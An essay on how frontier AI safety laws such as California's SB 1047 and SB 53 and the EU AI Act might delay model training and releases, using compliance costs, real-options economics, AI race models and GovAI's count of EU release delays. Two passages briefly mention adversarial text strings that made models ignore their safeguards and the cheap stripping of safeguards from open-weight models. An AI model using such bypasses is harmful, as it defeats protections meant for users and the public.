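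At the recent rate of progress, a 21-day delay equals about 0.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is far too little for outsiders to detect but would still matter to the company. Anthropic's reported computing bill for 2025 works out at $20 million a day, so leaving all its chips idle for three weeks would cost $420 million, more than eight times the annual compliance budget of $50 million. Staff would normally find other uses for the chips, but avoiding even a small fraction of that loss would justify paying an auditor to start early. Companies therefore have a strong reason to schedule legal duties so that they don't cause delays, wherever the law allows it.

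SB 1047 would have been most likely to cause delay at the start of training, because a company would have needed its security measures, shutdown capability and safety protocol in place before it began. Companies often wait months for chips and data-centre space, and they could do this work while they wait. A developer that started writing its first protocol only when the chips were ready might have lost months, since Anthropic's first policy took months to write. For later models, it would mostly have had to revise the same document.

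In its July letter, Anthropic also identified two ways the draft could have caused avoidable delays. The draft required companies to describe their tests in reproducible detail before training, but a training run can last several months, and staff may change their tests as they learn about the model. A company might have had to choose between using outdated tests and spending a long time planning before training. The August amendments largely fixed this by moving the requirement for specific tests to the period before release. Anthropic also warned that one passage could be read as forbidding outside testing until someone had tested the model. If a company's own tests and the outside tests each took three weeks, running them one after the other would take six weeks instead of three.

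The June version would have created a more serious obstacle by requiring developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. In the final version, the audit was annual and no longer a condition of each release, so an auditor who fell behind schedule could no longer hold up a particular model.

The table applies the same reasoning to the main duties. The delays are rough judgements based on the order in which the work is done, and only companies' internal schedules could confirm them.

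| Duty | When staff can do the work | Likely delay with ordinary planning | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework or protocol | Before training, with updates for later models | None | Under SB 1047, leaving the first draft until the chips are ready |
| Security and shutdown capability (SB 1047) | While waiting for chips | None if the controls already work | Unfinished security work when training should start |
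| Tests for dangerous capabilities | On early versions, then briefly on the final one | None to a few days | Starting when the model is finished, which could add one to three weeks |
| Transparency report | During testing | None, or a day to add final results | Disagreement over what to publish |
| Internal-use summaries and yearly audits | On a calendar separate from releases | None | A deadline that takes experts away from an imminent release |
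| Incident report | After an incident | None | A short deadline that distracts staff from the response |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk (SB 1047) | After the risk assessment | None if the risk is acceptable | A dangerous test result or a court order, with no fixed limit |

Testing accounts for most of the delay under the three state laws that are in force or soon will be. A company that already tests each model thoroughly before release would need to add almost nothing. A company that does little testing could lose a few weeks if it decides to do more, although SB 53 lets it choose the tests. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's pre-training procedures, as ZwillGen notes, so it should not delay the start of training.

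### Liability

A company might also slow down because it fears a lawsuit, even if it can finish every required document on time. It might run more tests than the law requires, or hold back a model that its engineers consider ready.

Supporters argued that SB 1047 mostly restated existing law. A developer whose carelessness contributed to a disaster could already face a negligence suit, and Zvi thought the developer would probably lose. Brookings likewise argued that the bill mainly clarified what reasonable care meant for a frontier developer. A clear standard can make a company more willing to act, because it knows what a court will look for.

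But the bill also added penalties based on the cost of training and gave the attorney general clear authority to sue. Brookings described the amended bill as allowing such suits only after a critical harm had occurred or when one was imminent. Anthropic and Zvi read the amendments as requiring actual or imminent harm for large penalties, but allowing the attorney general to seek an injunction earlier. The difference matters for timing because an injunction, unlike a fine, could stop a model.

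Suppose a developer saw a 2 percent chance that a court would block its next model for 90 days. The expected delay would be 1.8 days. The developer would still have good reason to fear the full 90, especially if a rival was about to release a similar model, and it might spend an extra week on tests to reduce the risk. That week would be longer than the expected delay from a court order.

Encina Advisors gave a technical reason to take this fear seriously. Researchers had found a way to generate strings of text that made several different models ignore their safeguards. A developer that knows its safeguards can fail may find it difficult to state that no unreasonable risk remains. The argument is partly right, but jailbreaking a model does not create a risk of mass casualties if the model lacks the ability to help anyone cause them. Stating that the remaining risk is reasonable becomes harder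 as models become more capable, and the difficulty would then reflect a real danger as well as a legal one.

SB 53 largely avoids the problem. It does not forbid a release or make a developer liable for harm that a user causes, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company spending billions of dollars on computing, that fine alone is a weak reason to delay a release.

### Researchers' attention

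Only a few people may understand a new model well enough to assess it, and they may also be the people the company most needs to finish it. A compliance budget doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if staff were interchangeable.

Suppose 20 researchers on a post-training team of 100 each spend two weeks on legal documents during a six-month cycle. Together they spend 40 of the team's 2,600 working weeks, or about 1.5 percent. If the rest of the team could absorb the work evenly, the cycle would take about three days longer. If those 20 people were the only ones who could run the final training stage, and all stopped at once, the cycle could take two weeks longer. A company can reduce this loss by having technical writers draft the documents and researchers only check them.

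Anthropic raised the same concern about emergencies, asking for 15 days to report an incident because it thought a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people responding than to help. SB 53 adopted the longer deadline for most incidents, but New York and Illinois did not. Reportable incidents should be rare under all three laws, and when one occurs, the company will probably have stopped normal work on the model anyway.

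### Published documents as evidence

Safety documents can also create costs after publication. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered how good a company's safety protocol was and whether the company had followed it. Anthropic favoured this approach because it gave companies a reason to write protocols that worked, and described the protocols as public records of what each company considered a reasonable standard of care.

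The same record can help someone suing the company. If a developer promises a certain test and skips it, a plaintiff can cite the broken promise. If its researchers write that a dangerous capability is "possible", a plaintiff can argue after a disaster that the company knew of the risk. This could happen under SB 53 too. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of that law's disclosure duties, but an injured person could still use a published framework as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

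Lawyers will therefore want to read these documents closely, and they may ask researchers to remove frank statements. The review can run alongside testing, so it is more likely to make the documents less frank than to add time. A vague report might satisfy the lawyers but give the public very little information, which would undermine the law's purpose without slowing the developer down.

### Open-weight models

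The objection about open-weight models was stronger than most. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor later users, or repair or shut down the copies they have downloaded. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible development but wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm the open-source community.

Some critics focused on the shutdown requirement. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would destroy open-source AI, because developers could not switch off models running on other people's machines. According to Brookings, an ambiguous early passage made this reading understandable. The final amendments resolved the ambiguity by limiting the duty to models under the developer's control.

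Liability was a more lasting problem. If someone modified an open model using less than $10 million of computing, the original developer was still responsible for taking reasonable care over the result. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A court might decide that publishing the weights of a dangerous model was careless, however good its original safeguards were. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics worried this liability would discourage Meta from publishing weights and hurt start-ups that could not afford to train their own models. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design.

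SB 1047 might therefore have reduced the number of powerful open-weight releases, which would have slowed the start-ups and academic researchers who depended on them. The effect on the most capable models would have been smaller, because a developer can train a model and use it internally without publishing the weights. Frontier developers also learn from outside discoveries, some of which would have come later or not at all, but nobody in this dispute estimated how much that would have slowed them. The objection hardly applies to SB 53, which lets a developer publish the weights as long as it also publishes the required transparency report.

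### Companies just above the threshold

Compliance costs weigh more on a smaller company because some of them are fixed. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work for one large model as for three.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, argued that SB 1047 would create arbitrary obstacles for the industry. Encina Advisors, relying on an interview published by the same firm, warned that start-ups could not tell which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, and that more of them would cross it as computing power grew. The bill's text addresses much of this, because the threshold was based on the cost of the computing used in training, at average market prices, so salaries and data purchases did not count. Cheaper computing would also have made a model of a given size less likely to reach $100 million, though new companies could still have crossed the threshold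 if they raised enough money to train larger models.

Falling computing prices would have created a different kind of unfairness, because the first company to reach a new level of capability would have carried the full burden. Suppose one company trained a model for $110 million, and a rival trained an equally large one after prices had fallen 15 percent. The rival would have paid $93.5 million and had no duties, although its model posed the same risk.

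SB 53 avoids this by using the company's revenue instead of the model's cost. For a frontier developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue line and spends $250 million a year on computing, a compliance cost of $5 million a year would equal 2 percent of its computing budget, about three times Anthropic's share in the earlier example. That could hurt a company with little cash, but it is unlikely to persuade one to stay small, since slightly more revenue would cover the expense. It also would not slow the frontier much, because companies of that size rarely produce the most capable model.

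### Whether a law that delays nothing is worth passing

Critics can reasonably ask what a modest bill achieves if it costs so little. A law that only requires what every developer already does would add paperwork and perhaps give the public false confidence.

But the developers did not all behave alike. Anthropic told Newsom in August 2024 that some companies still had no safety plan, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing specifically prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. Anthropic saw very little downside in requiring honesty on these points. It later endorsed SB 53, which it preferred to SB 1047 because SB 53 required disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures.

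A legal duty can also protect a company that keeps its promises. Suppose two developers have each promised three weeks of testing, and one skips it to release first. The other must either release second or skip its own tests. If both risk a penalty and public exposure for breaking the promise, each has less reason to fear that the other will skip testing. Senator Scott Wiener's office made this argument for SB 53, saying that it would turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field.

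This benefit comes with some delay, because a developer that would otherwise have skipped its tests releases up to three weeks later. A modest bill improves safety most at companies that were cutting corners, which are also the companies it is most likely to slow.

Incident reports and whistleblower protections can be useful without affecting the development schedule. In SB 53, the California Legislature said that reporting would let the government assess and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerged. But government staff have to read those reports and act on them, and the Department of Justice planned its share of the work around eight employees.

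## Can the possibility of stricter rules alone change when a model is trained?

A developer that can meet every requirement of current law on time might still postpone a training run because it fears a stricter law. If a legislature might ban the release of certain models next spring, a company about to spend a billion dollars on training this winter has a reason to wait until the legislature decides.

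Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, worked out when a firm should wait in this way. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, wanted to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply, and his 1983 journal article kept the same central idea. He assumed that a firm cannot undo an investment and that useful information keeps arriving. In each period the firm can commit itself or wait. Waiting costs it some output, or makes the project dearer to build, but the next piece of news may show that the project would have been a mistake. The firm should therefore invest now only if

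cost of delay > probability of a mistake × size of the mistake

The value of waiting is what the firm gains by postponing the commitment. Bernanke showed that it applies even to firms that enjoy gambling, so it doesn't come from a dislike of risk. Even a project with a large expected profit can be worth postponing if the firm will soon learn something that might change its mind.

Bernanke compared the right to start a project with a stock option, which its owner gives up by using it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach, known as real options theory, in a 1994 textbook.

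### A billion-dollar training run

Suppose a training run costs I and produces a model worth V to the developer. With probability p, a strict rule arrives after the developer has committed its money, and the model is then worth only L. The developer could instead wait one period, see whether the rule arrives, and train only if it doesn't. Waiting costs it a share d of V, because a model released later earns money for less time.

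If the developer trains now, its expected profit is

(1 − p)V + pL − I

If it waits, and L is less than I, it will train only if there is no strict rule. Its expected profit is then

(1 − p)((1 − d)V − I)

Waiting gives the higher profit only when

d < p(I − L) / ((1 − p)V)

This is Bernanke's rule in different notation. The expected cost of delay is (1 − p)dV, and the probability of a mistake times its size is p(I − L).

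A training run might cost $1 billion and produce a model worth $3 billion, or $0.5 billion under a strict rule. If the rule has a 20 percent chance of arriving, the developer should wait only if waiting costs less than 4.2 percent of the model's value. If the chance is 50 percent, the limit is 16.7 percent. Starting at once would earn an average profit of $1.5 billion in the first case and $0.75 billion in the second. It would lose money on average only if the chance of a strict rule exceeded 80 percent.

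If the model earns its value evenly over the 12 months before a successor replaces it, and delaying the model doesn't delay its successor, each month of delay costs 8.3 percent of the model's value. The table uses this rate to convert these percentages into the longest time a developer would wait for news about the rule.

| Chance of the rule | Model worth $2.95bn under the rule | Model worth $0.5bn under the rule | Model worth nothing under the rule |
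|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | No wait | 7 days | 14 days |
| 20% | No wait | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | No wait | 61 days | 122 days |

The amounts are invented, but they give a sense of scale. Under good conditions, analysts using the Epoch Capabilities Index could detect a one-time delay of about ten weeks. In the middle case, waiting that long would be worthwhile only if developers thought the strict rule was at least slightly more likely than not and expected to find out within those ten weeks.

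The example also assumes that a developer that waits can save the whole $1 billion. A company that has already contracted for its chips may have to pay for them anyway. Suppose $700 million is already committed and the chips have no other use. The developer can then save only $300 million by not training, which is less than the $500 million the model would be worth even under the strict rule, so it has no reason to wait. If it could use the chips to serve customers or train something else, training would mean giving up the value of that use, and waiting can become worthwhile again.

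### Why only a severe rule matters

If L is greater than I, however, the developer would train the model even after the strict rule arrived, so the news could not change its decision. It would only lose money by waiting.

Bernanke reached the same conclusion more generally. The value of waiting depends only on the possible outcomes that would make a firm regret its investment, so better or more likely good news doesn't change it. The economist Yishay Maoz calls this Bernanke's "Bad News Principle".

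News has to be very bad to affect the decision to start a training run. The $3 billion model would have to lose two thirds of its value before its developer regretted spending $1 billion on it. The previous section's deliberately high estimate of compliance costs was $50 million a year, which would leave the model worth $2.95 billion. A developer may not know whether it will have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, or whether another state will require audits, but no answer to either question would make it regret the run.

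A modest bill can therefore make waiting worthwhile only if it makes a severe rule seem more likely. It might do this by giving a state the staff, definitions and incident reports it would need to enforce a ban. But the bill could also make a severe rule seem less likely, because legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel less pressure to pass another, and published test results may reassure them.

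A lower chance of a strict rule can lead a developer to train a model sooner. Suppose a developer expects to learn in about five weeks whether a strict rule will be adopted, and waiting until then would cost it 10 percent of the model's value. If it thinks the rule has a 50 percent chance, it expects to make $850 million by waiting and $750 million by training now, so it waits. If a modest bill lowers the chance to 20 percent, it expects to make $1.36 billion by waiting and $1.5 billion by training now, so it trains now.

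How much one bill changes these expectations depends on how much developers already know. Bernanke illustrated this with an urn of black and white marbles. The share of each colour represents an investor's belief, and each new event adds a marble. Suppose black marbles stand for signs of a severe rule. An urn with one black marble in five and an urn with 20 in 100 both imply a 20 percent chance of such a rule. One more black marble raises the chance to 33 percent in the small urn but only to 21 percent in the large one. Bernanke found that an investor with few marbles commits less money, because the next marble could change the estimate so much.

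Frontier AI laws are recent, so developers have few past cases to judge from, and a single bill could change their expectations considerably. Even so, if a modest bill doubled the perceived chance of a severe rule from 5 to 10 percent, the longest worthwhile wait would rise only from three days to seven. Developers also have reasons to fear severe rules that have little to do with state bills, such as the federal order against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

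Comparing L and I can miss a reason to delay investment, as Bernanke's main example shows. In it, a country imports energy from suppliers who have just formed a cartel, and nobody knows how long the cartel will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they cannot convert one kind into the other. Investment can collapse even though building seems better than keeping the resources, because an investor who builds one kind can no longer use those resources for the other.

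A developer could face the same choice between a large model and a small one. Suppose each costs $1 billion and the developer has enough chips for only one. The small model is worth $2 billion with or without a rule restricting large models. The large one is worth $3 billion without the rule and $1.3 billion with it. Both are profitable either way, but if the rule has a 20 percent chance of being adopted, the developer should still wait to find out as long as waiting reduces the model's value by less than 5 percent. Waiting lets it avoid building the large model when the small one would be worth more.

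A rule can therefore give a developer a reason to wait if it would change which project they prefer, even if every project stays profitable. A modest bill rarely changes that preference. It would leave the large model worth $2.95 billion, still far more than the small one.

### Uncertainty that no vote will settle

Waiting is useful only if the developer will soon learn something. Bernanke noted that uncertainty does not affect an investment decision if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. A governor's decision due in two weeks can therefore delay a training run more than a general worry that AI laws will become stricter over the next decade.

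Suppose developers see a 20 percent chance of a strict rule in the next year, with no vote scheduled. Waiting one month would let a developer avoid only the 1.8 percent chance that the rule arrives in that month. Avoiding that risk is worth less than half a percent of the model's value, while the delay costs 8.3 percent. The developer should train now, although it faces the same yearly risk as before.

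*Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a firm that knows the government will change its tax rate once but doesn't know what the new rate will be. The firm always stops investing for some time before the announcement. The pause is short if the possible rates are close together, and if the change is far away, the firm keeps investing at first. After the announcement, the firm carries out the postponed projects, producing a temporary investment boom that is larger if the new rate is low.

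If training followed this pattern, uncertainty would cause a one-time delay, and developers would later recover part of it. Like Stokey's firm, a developer can save its cash and project ideas for later, but it cannot save computing time. A chip that stands idle in January cannot do two months' work in February. The developer would therefore recover less of the delay than Stokey's firm, unless it had used the chips in the meantime for something that also helped the next model, such as small experiments.

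### What rivals do to the value of waiting

Stokey's firm can also wait because nobody else is likely to take its projects. A retailer that owns a building site can still open a shop there next year. If several firms could use the same site, Stokey argued, none would wait, because each would want to be first. Frontier developers are somewhere between these cases. A rival can't take a company's planned model but can release a similar one earlier and win customers.

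*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms competing for one patent, whose value rises and falls at random. Each firm chooses when to pay for a research project, which then has a constant chance of success in each period. The first to succeed gets the whole patent.

A firm with no rival would wait until its project was worth much more than it cost. With an interest rate of 5 percent, no expected growth in the patent's value and 30 percent annual volatility, the firm should wait, under Weeds's formula, until the project is worth 2.5 times its cost. If two identical firms compete and the first to invest takes everything, each wants to invest just before the other. This removes the value of waiting, so they invest as soon as the project is worth slightly more than its cost.

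In Weeds's own model, the first firm to invest may still lose the patent, and competition can also make firms wait longer than a single firm would. Once one firm starts its research, the other has less to gain by holding back and soon follows. The first firm gets only a short lead and sets off a costly race. Because both firms foresee this, they may put off starting. Weeds compared them to long-distance runners who stay together for most of the race because nobody wants to start the sprint.

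This kind of joint delay seems less likely among frontier developers. It depends on each firm seeing when the other starts and responding quickly. A competitor can see a new data centre, but it may not learn about a training run until the model comes out. The companies are also already racing, so holding back one model would not stop the race.

Other work suggests that rivalry usually shortens the wait but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. *Real Options in an Oligopoly Market* describes a 2002 result by Steven Grenadier, in which firms stop waiting altogether as the number of competitors approaches infinity. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so waiting could still have some value. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* considers firms that don't know their rivals' costs. It finds that the best time to invest lies between the moment a project first breaks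 even and the later date a monopolist would choose, depending on how much the firm fears that a rival will go first.

In the training example, rivals change d. Suppose a five-week wait alone would reduce the model's value by 10 percent, and a rival's earlier release would reduce it by another 15 percent. The 25 percent total exceeds the 16.7 percent limit, so the developer trains now even if the strict rule has a 50 percent chance. If the rule threatens every developer equally and all of them wait, the extra 15 percent loss disappears. Waiting then becomes worthwhile, as long as nobody expects a lasting lead from going first. The same threat could therefore lead every company to wait, or none, depending on what each expects the others to do. A competitor outside the rule's reach makes joint waiting harder because it has no reason to wait.

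### Long construction times and dearer capital

A data centre takes much longer to build than a model takes to train, so the company has chances to stop before it has spent most of the money. Uncertain rules may therefore delay data centres less than one might expect for a commitment that lasts years.

Suppose a company is considering a data centre that costs $10 billion and will be worth $15 billion, or $5 billion if a strict rule arrives. The chance of the rule is 20 percent, and the company will know in six months whether it is coming. If starting now means committing the whole sum, the company should wait as long as the delay costs less than 8.3 percent of the centre's value. A six-month delay would lose 5 percent of a ten-year working life, so waiting would be worthwhile.

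Suppose construction takes two years and the company spends only $1 billion in the first six months, half of which it could recover by selling the site. If the strict rule arrives, the company can stop and lose $500 million. The limit falls to 0.8 percent, below the 5 percent cost of waiting, so it should start building. If the news might also be good, uncertainty can be a reason to build earlier, because a company that has already started can benefit from good news six months sooner than one that waited.

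The possibility of stricter rules can also affect investment by making it more expensive to raise money. If lenders and shareholders worry that a ban could ruin a project, they may demand a higher return. This effect doesn't depend on a company waiting for news about the rules, so it can last as long as the worry does.

A higher required return affects data centres more than training runs because data centres take longer to pay back. If investors want 12 percent a year instead of 10, a payment due in one year loses about 2 percent of its present value, while ten equal yearly payments lose about 8 percent. A data centre expected to be worth 5 percent more than its cost would no longer be worth building, but a training run worth three times its cost would still be worth doing. If companies built fewer data centres year after year, progress could continue at a slower rate instead of being delayed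 once.

Part of the higher return makes up for the chance that the project will fail, which the expected profits in the examples already include. Only the additional return that investors demand for bearing the risk is a new cost, so adding the whole increase would count the chance of failure twice.

### Haste before a deadline

Uncertainty about policy can also speed up investment if projects that start early stay under the current rules. A company may hurry to build while a tax credit is available because the government might soon abolish it. An AI law that exempts existing models similarly encourages developers to train models sooner.

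Suppose a developer could launch a model before it was fully ready and so protect it from a possible strict rule. Launching early reduces the model's value by a share h. On the normal schedule, the developer earns V − I if the rule doesn't arrive, and abandons the project if it does. Hurrying pays when

h < p(V − I) / V

With the earlier $3 billion model and a 20 percent chance of a strict rule, the developer would accept a loss of up to 13.3 percent, or $400 million, to train early. With a 50 percent chance, it would accept up to $1 billion. Fear of a strict rule can therefore make a developer train sooner if the rule exempts existing models, even though the same fear makes it wait when the rule covers every model.

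The EU's AI Act contains such an exemption. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released earlier into compliance. Newer models usually replace a frontier model within two years, so the extra time could cover most of the period in which it earns money.

The value of that time depends on how much the duties cost. If a developer could avoid a full $50 million in compliance costs by meeting the deadline, it would give up at most 1.7 percent of the value of a $3 billion model to do so. That saving might persuade a company to launch a few days early, but not to release a seriously unfinished model. Much of the cost would remain, because the company would still need staff and procedures for its next model.

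Which part of the work developers rush depends on the step that triggers the rule. The EU deadline depends on when a model enters the market, so a developer could meet it by shortening the final tests, which would be a bad result for a safety law. SB 53 created a smaller incentive of the same kind. A model released in December 2025 needed no transparency report, though the company still had to publish a framework in January. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training, so a similar exemption would have rewarded companies for starting their training runs early.

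Rushing to release models before a deadline can also distort measurements of the law's effect. If companies release two models in July instead of August, progress will seem fast before the deadline and slow after it, even if the companies keep working at the same speed.

### Other ways to respond

A developer worried about new rules can also change what it builds, where it builds, or how it spends its money. Many of these changes make waiting less attractive because they reduce what the developer would lose under a strict rule.

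A developer may train a slightly smaller model to avoid a law that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose its preferred run would use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produce a model worth $3 billion, and cutting the run by a third would reduce that value by 5 percent. The developer would lose $150 million to save at most $50 million, so it would train the larger model. If its preferred run were only just over the threshold, a small cut might be worthwhile. A modest law could therefore lead developers to train a few models just below 10²⁶ FLOP without much affecting the largest ones.

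The saving would usually be less than $50 million. Most duties under the state laws fall on the company, and a large developer with one model above the threshold needs a safety framework whatever the size of its next model. A strict rule on large models would give developers a much stronger reason to keep their models small. They might also move some computing from training to answering questions, which doesn't count towards the threshold.

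If a rule applies only to training in one place, a developer can move the run. Suppose moving would cost $300 million. Even if the strict rule took effect, the model would still be worth $2.7 billion after the cost of the move, so the developer would have no reason to delay training to find out whether the rule was coming. But moving would not avoid the state laws or the EU's duties if the developer still offered the model in those markets.

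Bernanke extended his argument to projects that a firm can enlarge later, investing a little now and adding more as it learns. In the training example, suppose the developer can spend $200 million on the first part of the run and decide whether to spend the other $800 million after the news arrives. If the strict rule comes, the developer stops and loses $200 million instead of $500 million. At a 20 percent chance of the rule, the limit on d falls from 4.2 to 1.7 percent, or from 15 days of waiting to six.

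Developers can also prepare more projects than they intend to finish. Stokey describes a 2012 model by Lee in which greater uncertainty leads investors to create more opportunities and then choose among them more strictly. Similarly, a developer could test several small designs before deciding which one to train at full size. The experiments take time and chips, but the company learns from them whatever the legislature does.

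The chance of a stricter rule can lead a developer to invest in safety sooner, which gives it less reason to delay training. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million now on tests and safeguards that would raise its model's value under a strict rule from $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion. At a 20 percent chance of the rule, the expected benefit is $80 million, which exceeds the cost. The investment also lowers the limit on d from 4.2 to 0.8 percent, or about three days.

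Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They suggest that policymakers should use expected regulation to encourage firms to build their capacity for responsible AI. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two were controlled experiments. The studies cover many kinds of companies and concerns, including fairness and privacy, so they cannot show how much earlier a frontier developer would invest in safety or whether that work would delay a model.

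### Formal models of AI races

Most of the theory so far is about ordinary business investment. Some economists have modeled AI competition, but they usually study how fast companies develop AI under known rules, not how companies respond to the possibility of new ones.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a period in which AI systems increasingly automate AI research. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Reaching that endpoint earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' stakes. The period lasts 18 months if the developers race, and would last 69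 months under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff.

Gan expresses the incentive to race as the reduction in danger a developer would demand before accepting another month of delay. In the formula for a racing developer, this required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize. With three developers, Gan's values give 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule the figure would be r, or 0.25 percent, because a delay shared by everyone doesn't change who wins and the companies together take all of the danger into account.

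Gan also considers a case in which only one of three developers adopts the very slow pace that would be best under a common rule. Its two rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it falls to 6 percent if all three follow the rule. By the same reasoning, a rule that frightened only one company would slow frontier development much less than one that frightened all of them.

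A modest safety law has a quite different effect in this model. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on their speed. The accord doesn't slow the race. If companies have to raise the share of computing they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. According to Gan's timing formula, the period then shrinks from 18 months to about 16. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6 percent.

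That surprising increase in speed depends heavily on Gan's choice to leave revenue from customers during the period out of the companies' payoff. This lets the companies put 25 percent of their computing into safety and 75 percent into research, with none left to serve customers. Real developers need that revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably take some of the computing for safety from research as well as from serving customers.

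Gan's numbers are also largely assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. No value of κ produces that result if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. The model helps explain why a rule that binds every company differs from one company's caution, but it cannot predict how fast real companies would develop AI.

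According to Gan's summary, earlier models add some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that a larger reward for finishing first can weaken a team's incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to approach a safety limit that rises over time. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A slower pace is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. This supports the doubt that companies would all wait, because companies that cannot see each other's training runs have more reason to suspect that a rival has gone ahead.

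*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) covers less extreme dangers, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In its model, one developer sells access to its AI model to several businesses. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates its fees. The businesses then add their own safety training and compete for customers. The developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. A minimum safety standard increases investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. This resembles the difference between a modest bill and a severe rule in the training example, although Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and doesn't model when the developer trains.

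None of these results directly measures how long a developer would wait for news about a law, but Gan's calibration suggests a smaller loss from delay than the one used earlier. Leaving aside the safety benefit of moving more slowly, a month's delay reduces a racing developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, instead of 8.3 percent. With a 20 percent chance of the strict rule, it would then be worth waiting up to about six weeks, instead of 15 days. A ten-week wait becomes worthwhile at a chance of about 27 percent, instead of 54 percent. The modest bill itself still provides no reason to wait, but a developer that loses little by being late would respond more strongly to a bill that made a severe rule seem more likely.

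## What happened to AI releases and progress once rules applied?

Frontier developers have now worked under several sets of rules for long enough to leave a record. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, for nearly the whole history of large language models. In one respect the GDPR is much stricter than a modest safety bill, because it can forbid a company to train a model on information about people. Its record gives some idea of what developers do when a rule really restricts them.

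### Late and missing releases in Europe

The most thorough count of European delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their availability in the US, the EU and the UK. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

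GovAI reports 68 cases in total. That is roughly the sum of 11 percent of 375 (about 41) and 7 percent of 375 (about 26), so a model that arrived late in both markets was probably counted twice.

The cases rarely involved the best model of the day. People in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). People in the EU waited once, when Anthropic opened its Claude 3 Opus web app to them 71 days late while the model led the index, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API as early as American developers.

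The 71-day delay kept Europeans from using the chatbot, but it did not lower the world's best ECI score, because Anthropic had already trained Claude 3 Opus and was selling it in the US. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, 71 days of progress equals about 2.7 points. GovAI measured access to models in a market, which can get much worse while training continues at full speed.

GovAI could also miss delays, because it compared release dates between markets and a delay that affected every market equally would not appear in its data. If a company held a model back for two weeks worldwide to finish a European document, its American and European customers would still get the model on the same day, and GovAI would record no delay.

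Some press coverage claimed more than the data supported. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that EU data protection rules were stalling AI adoption, but GovAI counted releases and did not measure how many people or businesses used the models.

### What caused the delays

Companies rarely explain a missing release in full, so GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each one. It tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others it pointed to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases fall in neither group.

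These judgements could be wrong in either direction, because some companies may blame a law they dislike and others may keep quiet about a dispute while negotiating with a regulator. The report received outside feedback but no formal peer review. Even if a third of the 56 attributions were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause in about 37 of the 68 cases, or more than half.

GovAI identified data protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models, probably because a face or voice easily identifies a person. Markeviciute reported that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had sometimes led companies to delay or withhold models.

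The study found that companies delayed or withheld fewer models in the UK than in the EU, even though the UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to training language models. If so, companies were responding to how officials might apply the law as well as to its wording.

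The comparison is imperfect because the two markets differ in other ways. A company launching across the EU has to support many more languages. The EU also has laws that the UK lacks, including the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies run their platforms. Companies often cite this act when they hold back a product.

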